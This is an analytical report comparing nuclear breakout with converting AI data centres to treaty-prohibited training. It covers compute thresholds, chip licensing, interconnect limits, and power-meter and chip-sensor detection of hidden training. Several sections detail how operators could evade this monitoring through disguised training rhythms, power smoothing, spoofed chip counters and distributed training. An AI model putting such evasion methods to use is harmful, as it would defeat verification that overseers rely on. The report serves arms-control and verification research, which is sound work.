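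The number of usable machines is uncertain too. Nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were installed but not running when the attacks began. Idle machines are less likely to break when the power fails or the ground shakes, so Iran might be able to salvage some of them. It might also have machines made after 2021 and never installed. To equip a site with 3,132 centrifuges, Iran would need most of the idle ones to have survived, or a hidden reserve, or both.

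The times in the table don't include building a secret plant and installing its centrifuges, so "less than a month" does not mean that Iran could have had the material within a month of the strikes. They also leave out the work on the weapon itself. The attacks damaged the facilities at Isfahan where Iran had planned to turn uranium into metal, and killed several scientists who had worked on weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security called estimates of how long the weapon work would take "fraught with uncertainty".

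Intelligence agencies could discover a secret site. Iran Watch points out that the June attacks showed how deeply Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme, which makes it risky for Iran to move uranium or set up centrifuges. But agencies might find a site before the first centrifuge arrives or miss it for years, so a government has no figure like the five days at Fordow to plan with.

The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Iran knows what survived. Inspectors could narrow it considerably by finding and measuring the 60% enriched uranium, without settling the older arguments about how well Iranian centrifuges perform. Establishing how many centrifuges Iran has would be harder.

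## How quickly could a declared AI data center be turned to prohibited training?

A large AI data center could probably switch from serving customers to training a model within days, and perhaps within hours, because the same chips can do both jobs. The training would then take from under an hour to several months, depending on the size of the site and the training run. A site with 100,000 advanced chips would need about seven hours to exceed the training limit in one proposed AI treaty, and about a month to complete a run a hundred times that limit.

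Training creates or improves an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs a finished model for users.

### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the comparison with uranium in an appendix. The main text likens chips to uranium. Chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, much as miners turn ore into uranium concentrate, and developers then use the chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. A footnote offers a closer match, in which a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data center is more like an enrichment plant, because data is the material that chips process.

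The footnote's version is more useful for thinking about breakout, because breakout time depends on how much work the machines can do. The same logic supplies counterparts for the other quantities in a breakout estimate:

| Enrichment | AI |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data center |
| Separative work, in SWU | Computing work, in FLOP |
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold |
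| Stock of enriched uranium | Existing model that a developer can train further |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement would forbid or control training.

In one respect, governments would find AI chips easier to control than centrifuges. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, while only one to three companies can do many of the steps in making AI chips. But Belfield accepts that the case for nuclear-style institutions weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing.

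The comparison between enrichment plants and AI data centers is inexact. A centrifuge does one job, while a chip runs whatever software its operator loads. A capable model also has many more uses than enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors rely on radiation to track material, and chips give off none.

The match between FLOP and separative work is even looser. Physics determines how much separative work it takes to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so the amount doesn't change over time. But the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall as developers find better methods, by a factor of about three a year according to a historical estimate. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes less strict over time.

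### How long a training run takes

The calculation has the same form as the one for centrifuges:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. The chips lose the rest waiting for data or for one another.

A data center with 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would do 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second at 40% utilization. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours.

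The figure of 10^24 comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want the United States and China to lead a treaty against building AI that far exceeds humans at all mental tasks. Their draft has three limits:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
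- Above 10^23 FLOP, the treaty bans further training of an existing model.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans all training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call the limits they chose best guesses. The lowest is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The highest is a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when they wrote, to leave some margin for improvements in training methods.

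The table applies the formula to these limits and to two larger runs. It includes two real sites, measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, projected that Colossus 2 in Tennessee would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives about 81,000 for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity, and Horinger as probably one of the largest in China.

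| Size of run (FLOP) | Horinger | 100,000 chips | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 10^23 | 52 minutes | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | 9 hours | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| 10^26 | 36 days | 29 days | 2.7 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 180 days | 145 days | 13 days |

These times assume that the whole site works on one run at 40% utilization. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that operators may divide a site among many jobs and users, and Colossus 2 has at least three corporate users. Synchronizing a million chips is also harder than synchronizing 100,000, so utilization at Colossus 2 might be below 40%.

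Other assumptions would shorten the times. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and calculations with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the table. Together, these changes would make every run 2.5 times as fast, so Colossus 2 would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 15 minutes. The estimates of each site's computing capacity are also uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, so it would take between 5 and 20 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP.

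Even with this uncertainty, any of the largest sites could exceed the 10^24 limit in less than a day.

### What a violator would have at the end

Seven hours is much shorter than Iran's breakout time of a week, but the two figures measure different things. A nuclear breakout gives a state enough material for a bomb, while a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model trained with less computing than the existing model DeepSeek-V3. The run breaks the treaty, but it doesn't necessarily give the state anything dangerous.

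In this respect, the 10^24 limit is more like the 3.67% cap on enrichment in the 2015 Iran deal than like the significant quantity. Iran could exceed that cap quickly and still be many months from a bomb's worth of material. The counterpart of the significant quantity would be the amount of training that produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows what that amount is.

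Breakout time depends heavily on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and thinks that companies could manage a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run by 2030. On the assumptions in the table, Colossus 2 would need about 13 hours for the GPT-4 run and more than 14 years for the larger one. A single declared site could therefore break out overnight if models become dangerous near the lower figure, but no existing site could do so in any useful time if the threshold is near the higher one.

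Without an agreement, these times would shrink quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the FLOP needed for a given capability also fall threefold a year, the largest site would reach that capability about ten times faster each year. A training run that takes a month now would take three days a year later. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods as well as the size of training runs, which they admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

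### The head start from existing models

A state that breaks out can train an existing model further instead of starting from nothing, just as Iran could have started from uranium it had already enriched. Developers call this post-training, and it is the reason for the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so another 10^23 would add only 2.5%. By this measure, an existing model gives a head start much like Iran's 60% enriched uranium, for which 97% of the work was done. The comparison is imperfect because another 10^23 FLOP of training may improve a model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the method and the data, while the last 3% of separative work always produces weapons-grade uranium.

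Existing models are also much harder to take away than Iran's enriched uranium, most of which Iran gave up under the 2015 deal. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and had published the weights of many of them. Anyone can copy published weights, so no government can recall every copy.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers published model weights a significant limitation of the nuclear comparison. Countries have often found that knowing how to design a bomb is not enough to build one, whereas a person with moderate skill in machine learning can use published weights to skip the most expensive step in developing a model. A treaty can still limit how much computing anyone applies to those models afterwards. But it cannot lengthen breakout time by shrinking the stock of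 published models, and shrinking the stock of enriched uranium was one of the two main ways the Iran deal did so.

### From inference to training

The delay in turning a data center to prohibited training comes from the changes that operators have to make. Chips hold no old material that has to work its way through, so a data center has no equivalent of a cascade's equilibrium time.

During inference, a chip or a small group of chips takes in a question and produces an answer. During training, each group works through some of the data, compares the model's output with the desired output and calculates a correction to every weight. The groups then combine their corrections and update the model. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

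**Software.** Operators serve models with programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes as built for inference. Training needs different programs but can run on the same chips. The same paper shows typical power use for training, fine-tuning and inference on one Nvidia product, the GB200. Many sites probably run training software already. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data center as one main job with smaller training jobs in the background.

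The links between chips are the most likely obstacle. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) compares a training site to one large supercomputer, while operators can spread inference over several sites. If a model has 100 billion weights and the correction to each weight takes up two bytes, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, which is much faster than a home internet line, takes 64 seconds, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting. By contrast, sending users 10,000 words of answers a second would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the same connection.

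An operator could therefore build an inference site that is poorly suited to training. Converting it would require new network equipment, which might take weeks or longer to install. But a site with fast links can handle both training and inference. Horinger appears to be one, since Huawei's documents describe its servers as designed mainly for training and running large models.

**Storage.** An inference site may need more storage before it can train a model. A training run must read a large body of data at high speed and regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let the run restart after a failure. A state could copy the data to the site in advance, and the copying might look like any other file transfer.

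If a chip could run AI models but not train them, no software change would make it usable for training. A country could serve its population with these inference-only chips and stay far from a breakout. Centrifuges have no equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the technologies that would need early development. Introducing them would not make the millions of general-purpose chips already in use any harder to convert.

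Some evidence suggests that switching machines from inference to training can be routine. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that its serving system ran inference on all of its machines during busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. A company that does this every day must be able to do it within hours. But DeepSeek was moving part of a system it had designed for both uses, which is easier than putting a whole site of 100,000 chips to work on a single training run.

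People also need time to prepare a training run. Belfield notes that companies do a lot of planning and internal checking before a major one. A government could do much of that before changing anything at the data center, just as a state could prepare the other parts of a bomb before enriching any uranium to weapons grade. This preparation would lengthen the time from decision to finished model, but inspectors at the site would not see it.

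### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a common type of training, most of the machine time usually goes to inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and only the weight adjustment is training in the narrow sense.

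Scher and colleagues avoid one loophole by defining training runs in their draft to include any process that optimizes a model's weights, and they explicitly name reinforcement learning. But such training is still not easy to recognize. A group of chips that solves mathematics problems for customers does much the same work as a group that solves them so that another group can learn from the results, so an inspector has to know where the answers go to tell them apart.

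The problem has no close equivalent in enrichment. A plant that makes reactor fuel also does most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, but the fuel is a physical stock that inspectors can weigh and governments can limit. Inference produces text, which takes up little space and which companies have many legitimate reasons to keep.

Reinforcement learning also makes networking less of an obstacle, because the chips that generate the model's attempts do not need to exchange corrections. Scher and colleagues say that methods that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning are a major risk to their proposed agreement. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the first and largest stage of training, but accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and post-training too.

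### Limiting the links between chips

Researchers have proposed several ways to slow conversion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI chips under an international agreement. Five of the eight sets include limits on the links between chips.

Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not exchange corrections fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to read anyone's code.

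At the speed and utilization used for the two real sites, a group of 128 H100s would need about 230 days to reach 10^24 FLOP on its own, and more than 60 years to reach 10^26. A site with 100,000 H100s in separate groups of that size would take just as long for a single training run. The limit does less to prevent post-training, because one group could reach 10^23 FLOP in 23 days.

But a violator can replace cables, so once a government has decided to ignore the treaty, the limit adds only the time technicians need to rewire the site. Inspectors who were still present might notice the work, as they noticed the new connections at Fordow. Scher and Thiergart also expect such limits to become less reliable with advances in distributed training, in which separate groups or sites work on one model while exchanging less data.

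The commercial cost could be considerable. Scher and Thiergart claim only that text inference would stay efficient, but a service that produces video must send out far more data. Operators would also no longer be able to move chips between jobs. The industry is heading in the opposite direction. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join very large clusters across regions.

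### Licenses and caps built into chips

Instead of limiting connections, governments could require chips that work only with a valid license. An outside authority would issue each license for a limited period or amount of computing, and the chip would stop working when the license ran out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", along with built-in limits on FLOP and chips that work only in fixed groups.

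Licensing has an advantage over link limits because a government that expels the inspectors also stops receiving new licenses. How much computing it could still do under its existing licenses depends on the size of the site. If each license lasted a week, the site with 100,000 chips would stop at about a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, but Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 within three days. Licenses for large sites would have to be very short, or limit the number of operations instead of the number of days.

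A cap on computing speed would do less to delay prohibited training. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 FLOP a second as a cluster capacity used in proposals, and 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run. A cluster with that capacity could reach the ceiling in under three days at 40% utilization.

The main objection is that the technology is not ready, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. A chip's owner has every opportunity to tamper with it, and that owner may be a government with excellent engineers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. They think adding such controls to existing chips might take another one or two years.

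Even if the technology worked perfectly, whoever issues the licenses could turn off another country's AI services, including those its hospitals or armed forces depend on. Few governments would accept this from a rival. A shared authority in which each side has a veto would have the same problem, because either side could shut down the other's services by refusing to renew their licenses.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

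Scher and colleagues would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. They chose 16 partly because it fits their thresholds. On their faster assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one.

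Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Moving them would cost money, and some sites would have to expand first. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, but they see a greater danger of authoritarian rule if companies go on to build superintelligence.

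Consolidation does not slow conversion and may speed it up, because it moves chips that were scattered across a country into a few places where an operator could join them together. Its benefit is that others can watch a few large sites more easily and disable them if necessary. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one includes consolidation, but they base their own analysis on consolidation because the other controls are easier to apply to chips in known places.

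### Turning the chips off

If inspectors cannot establish what a site is doing, the draft treaty requires the site to power down its chips and lets inspectors verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort that makes the whole system reliable, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from one point.

That argument is convincing for a company that breaks its own government's rules, but much weaker for a government that breaks a treaty, because it controls the power supply and can switch idle chips back on. Critics of the 2015 Iran deal had a similar worry about stored centrifuges, which could be reinstalled.

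Powering off the chips also stops whatever work they were doing. Inference is so widely used that closing even one large site could disrupt many businesses, so governments would hesitate to demand it on suspicion alone. A lower threshold also makes enforcement harder because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, it lets more actors commit a violation, and all of them have to be controlled.

### Should the chips exist at all?

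Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in the world. A country that kept its data centers could break out quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild its chip industry and data centers might need a decade or more. Their draft allows limits on new chip production to prevent stockpiling, but lets countries keep the chips they already have.

The 2015 Iran deal limited equipment more strictly, cutting installed centrifuges by about two-thirds. A comparable limit on chips would have to be much tighter. At 40% utilization, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. For a 10^26 FLOP training run to take a full year, a country could keep only about 8,000 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2. For a 10^24 FLOP run, it could keep only 80. Limits this low would require removing almost all of the chips that now serve users.

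Scher and colleagues consider that sacrifice too great. They are optimistic that strong verification and governments willing to enforce the treaty would stop a violator even with the chips in place. Their treaty would therefore depend much more on quick detection than the Iran deal did. With a breakout time of a year, inspectors could be a month late and there would still be time to respond, but at Colossus 2 even a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be over in two weeks.

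## Would monitoring catch hidden training in time?

Sensors would probably detect undisguised training within minutes at a data center that claims to run only inference. In simulations, a power meter on the whole site caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The most effective disguise made individual readings much less reliable, but the meter still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. Researchers have not yet tested the method on a real data center.

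Whether an alarm after a day is soon enough depends on the size of the training run. A site with 100,000 advanced chips would take about seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, the main limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and about a month to reach 10^26. The alarm would come early in the longer run, but about 17 hours after the shorter one had finished.

The verifier, a foreign government or an international body, also has to do this without trusting the operator, who controls the chips, software and building.

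### Inspecting chips afterwards

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal for monitoring, with nuclear inspections as a precedent. Each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, at moments the operator could not predict. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, so it does not reveal the model. The operator would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check them for tampering and compare their fingerprints with the records. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to a hidden one.

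Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips. Shavit calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 770 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP. About 60 would be enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Watching for runs of 10^25 FLOP across 10 million chips worldwide would take roughly 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The system's main weakness is that it is slow, since it aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips trained a model to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the treaty limit, in 14 hours. At Shavit's rate of one fingerprint per chip every ten days, about 3% of the chips would hold a fingerprint from the second half of the run, when the model was already over the limit. Inspectors who checked 80 random chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of these fingerprints. By then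 the model would exist, and the operator could have copied it elsewhere.

Shavit notes that inspectors could catch a run before it finished by setting a lower threshold and sampling chips continuously. That could work for a run that lasts months, but hardly for one that lasts hours.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers.

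| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | log what each chip does | many existing chips may be too insecure |
| Network taps | record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | compare power use and similar measurements with the declared work | verifiers need trusted computers for the analysis |
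| Whistleblower programs | encourage staff to report violations | success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | look for inconsistencies | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | spy on the other side | other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover one another's gaps. But they expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. The layers that depend on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work.

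The report covers large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of chips running for several months. A verifier who has only hours needs a monitoring layer that works continuously and raises an alarm automatically. Not every technical design does this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a timestamped fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show, on request, that the declared work accounts for that data. Like Shavit's proposal, this would produce good evidence, but possibly only after the run had ended.

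Physical sensors are better suited to raising a quick alarm, and most of the recent experiments use them. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying a chip's activity from its power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. The 2026 experiments are the first serious test of that judgment.

### Why training shows in power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync, and each uses much less power while they pause to exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI data centers, an Nvidia H100's power use can drop by 80% within milliseconds.

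Because the chips pause together, the whole site's power use rises and falls with them. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, say this cycle usually repeats about once a second. In their model, power falls by about 30% during each pause. At a 100-megawatt site, that would be a drop of about 30 megawatts roughly every second.

Inference has no such regular pattern. Users' requests arrive at irregular times, and the mix of requests the chips are processing changes constantly, so the fluctuations blur together.

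The power swings are large enough to worry the companies that run power grids. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses a trace from a real facility to study whether such swings could destabilize a grid. There is little doubt, then, that the signal exists, but it is unclear how reliably a verifier could detect it when the data center's operator wants to hide it.

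### A power meter for the whole site

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, tested this in October 2026. Companies keep measurements from their facilities private, so the researchers simulated a data center using Ko and Zhu's model of training. One main job used 90% of the power for AI work, and several small training jobs ran in the background. The main job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the rest. The researchers had to build their own model of inference.

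The detector had to tell the two apart from five minutes of meter readings. A training run's rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. The detector therefore uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm did almost as well when the rhythm was steady, but caught only 23% of runs when the rhythm drifted moderately. A simple meter is enough if it takes two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

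At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off nearly three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. To avoid this, the researchers combined the readings over time and raised an alarm only when enough evidence had built up. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, the combined test gave three false alarms.

They then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. In 43 of the 46, the detector still caught at least 95% of runs in five minutes. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, and the combined test needed longer to catch it:

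| Time watched | Best-disguised runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

More time would not help much, because about one in eight of these runs left so little trace that the test would probably never have flagged them.

Disguising training also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model, by 93% for the most effective disguise and 267% for a related one. The verifier caught every run that used the second disguise within six hours. Both percentages come from training a tiny model, with 30 million weights, on a single chip. Adjusting the training settings reduced the 93% to 81%, and someone may find a disguise that needs less computing. The detection rates are therefore better supported than the estimates of extra computing, although both depend on how closely a real data center resembles the simulation.

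### How much computing could stay hidden?

A meter that detects a training rhythm cannot measure how large the run is, which matters because the draft treaty allows small runs. A verifier might hope to calculate the run's total operations from the site's energy use, since every operation uses some energy.

Monitoring energy use is a weak check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy different calculations use on Nvidia's older A100 chip. The amounts varied so much that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity without using a suspicious amount of energy. They could not rule out a worst case of 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip does some kinds of calculation faster than others.

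The training times worked out earlier assume that an open run achieves 40% of the chips' top speed. An operator who could hide computing at 41% of top speed could therefore hide a run that size, so monitoring total energy use alone would not rule out full-scale training.

More access helps a great deal. When the verifier could rerun the declared work and check the conditions under which the chips ran it, the hidden share fell to 5.9% in the best case. At a site with 100,000 chips, that share could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days, but 10^26 would take more than six months. Energy measurements therefore work best as a supplement to inspections of the declared work, since so little can be learned from them alone.

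### Sensors on individual chips

A verifier can get a clearer signal by measuring closer to the chips. Three studies from 2026 tried this.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used counters already built into Nvidia chips to record measures such as power use, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing.

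In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 680 of which were of disguised training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to record 23.4 hours of current from one H200. Its detector learned only what the permitted work looked like and flagged everything else, whereas the detectors in the other two studies learned to recognize training from examples.

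| Study | Overall result | Result on the hardest disguise tested | Length of each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | caught 43 to 87% | 5 to 30 seconds |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | caught 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 5 seconds |
| Kimpson | at least 99.9% of training flagged | caught at least 99.9% | 5 seconds |

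Kimpson ran the detector continuously, as a real verifier would. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, the shortest of which lasted five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. His result looks the best of the three partly because he did not include the disguise that was hardest to detect in the other two studies.

Disguise carried a penalty at this level too, reducing training speed by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Rahman and Tajdari found that training was harder to hide when it was spread over several chips, because the traffic between chips gave the detector more information. They caught at least 99.6% of the multi-chip training. That is encouraging, since any dangerous run would use many chips, but the largest group they tested had eight.

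The operator's software reads the chip counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the hardware prevents tampering, and such hardware is not yet available. A probe owned by the verifier avoids this problem, but someone has to install it on the operator's chips and guard it there.

### From one chip to a data center

An accuracy of 97 or 98% may not carry over to new kinds of work. Kimpson took two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp and ran them on his own recordings from the same model of chip. One mistook all inference that consisted of reading users' prompts for training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

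Kimpson's approach has a different weakness. It depends on good recordings of the permitted work. Scher and Thiergart, who had described the idea earlier, listed as an open question whether a workload's signature stays the same over time. Kimpson found that recordings from a single day were not enough, because a detector based on them flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

Faulty reference recordings can also make the detector fail without anyone noticing. With one flawed set, it missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on honest work, so it appeared to work perfectly. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the detector on known training. The flawed detector flagged only 0.17% of such training, while the sound one flagged all of it. Even this test would miss some flaws, so control over the original recordings is especially important.

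False alarms are another problem at scale. Kimpson's detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips trigger them together, as they should during a large training run. This seems workable, but none of the three studies tried it.

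Kimpson also tested only one model, with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. An operator might serve dozens of models to millions of users, so inspectors would need recordings of every kind of permitted work, and new ones whenever the operator introduced a new model.

### Honest work that looks like training

A site meter detects training by its rhythm, but other loads can produce a similar one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five such loads, and their detectors misclassified each as training at least 97% of the time. The five included an automatic power-control system and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. Companies that process large batches of documents overnight might produce a similar pattern.

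A verifier could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with interference from their own instruments. But the detector could then miss training that had one of the listed rhythms. Any small-scale training that an agreement allowed would also set off the detector.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but may have an innocent explanation. An operator with nothing to hide could settle the matter quickly by letting inspectors see the work. A refusal would give inspectors more reason for suspicion, though an operator might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

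### Smoothing for the grid

Operators already have good reasons to remove the signal, because large power swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Companies are learning to smooth these swings out. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this at a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 chips. Smoothing completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's power use and reduced performance by less than 3%.

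This is the most serious challenge to the claim that hiding training is expensive. The 93% cost applies to disguises that change the training itself. Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not model complete smoothing, which they acknowledge would erase the signal they look for. Nobody has run their detector on Meta's data, so some trace might survive, but a verifier could not rely on that.

Where separate equipment does the smoothing, the verifier could put the meter between that equipment and the chips. Otherwise an agreement might have to regulate smoothing, for example by requiring operators to declare it and suspend it during checks. The owners of the local grid might object. The probes on individual chips may be less vulnerable to smoothing because they pick up finer detail than a site meter, but the three studies did not test this.

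### Training that does not run in step

The site meter also depends on the chips working together. In distributed training, groups of chips train separate copies of a model and combine their results only occasionally. Developers want this because it lets them use chips in different places, linked by ordinary internet connections.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a worry that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also describes INTELLECT-1, a model whose training groups synchronized only once every 38 minutes. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 107 billion weights over a connection of one gigabit a second, and report a negligible loss of quality. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), these methods work better as models grow and do not need every group to synchronize at the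 same time.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed their detector for synchronized training, so most of their results do not apply here. Three other detectors caught between 47% and 100% of unsynchronized training, but only in one small test, which is too little evidence to rely on.

The rhythm may not disappear altogether. If the chips inside each group still work in step, each group has its own rhythm, and these rhythms partly cancel out only when a meter adds the groups together. Separate meters for smaller parts of a site might still detect them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also points to the registration of chip clusters, which makes evasion much harder and easier to detect. This form of training leaves a serious gap in the evidence at a declared data center, but verifiers have more options there than they would with chips scattered across a country.

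### Is that fast enough?

If the simulated results hold at real sites, a meter would catch most undisguised runs in about five minutes. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then need almost seven more hours to finish. At Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, it would need just over half an hour more.

Disguising the training leaves the verifier with less evidence but more time, because the operator needs more computing to get the same model. The table compares the earlier training times, increased by 93%, with the detection rates for the most effective disguise.

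| Size of an equivalent open run | Site | Time for the open run | Time for the disguised run | Chance of detection before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Colossus 2 | 38 minutes | 73 minutes | a little over 44% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 13 hours | 75 to 87% |
| 10^26 FLOP | Colossus 2 | 2.7 days | about 5 days | about 87% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 chips | 29 days | 56 days | about 87% |

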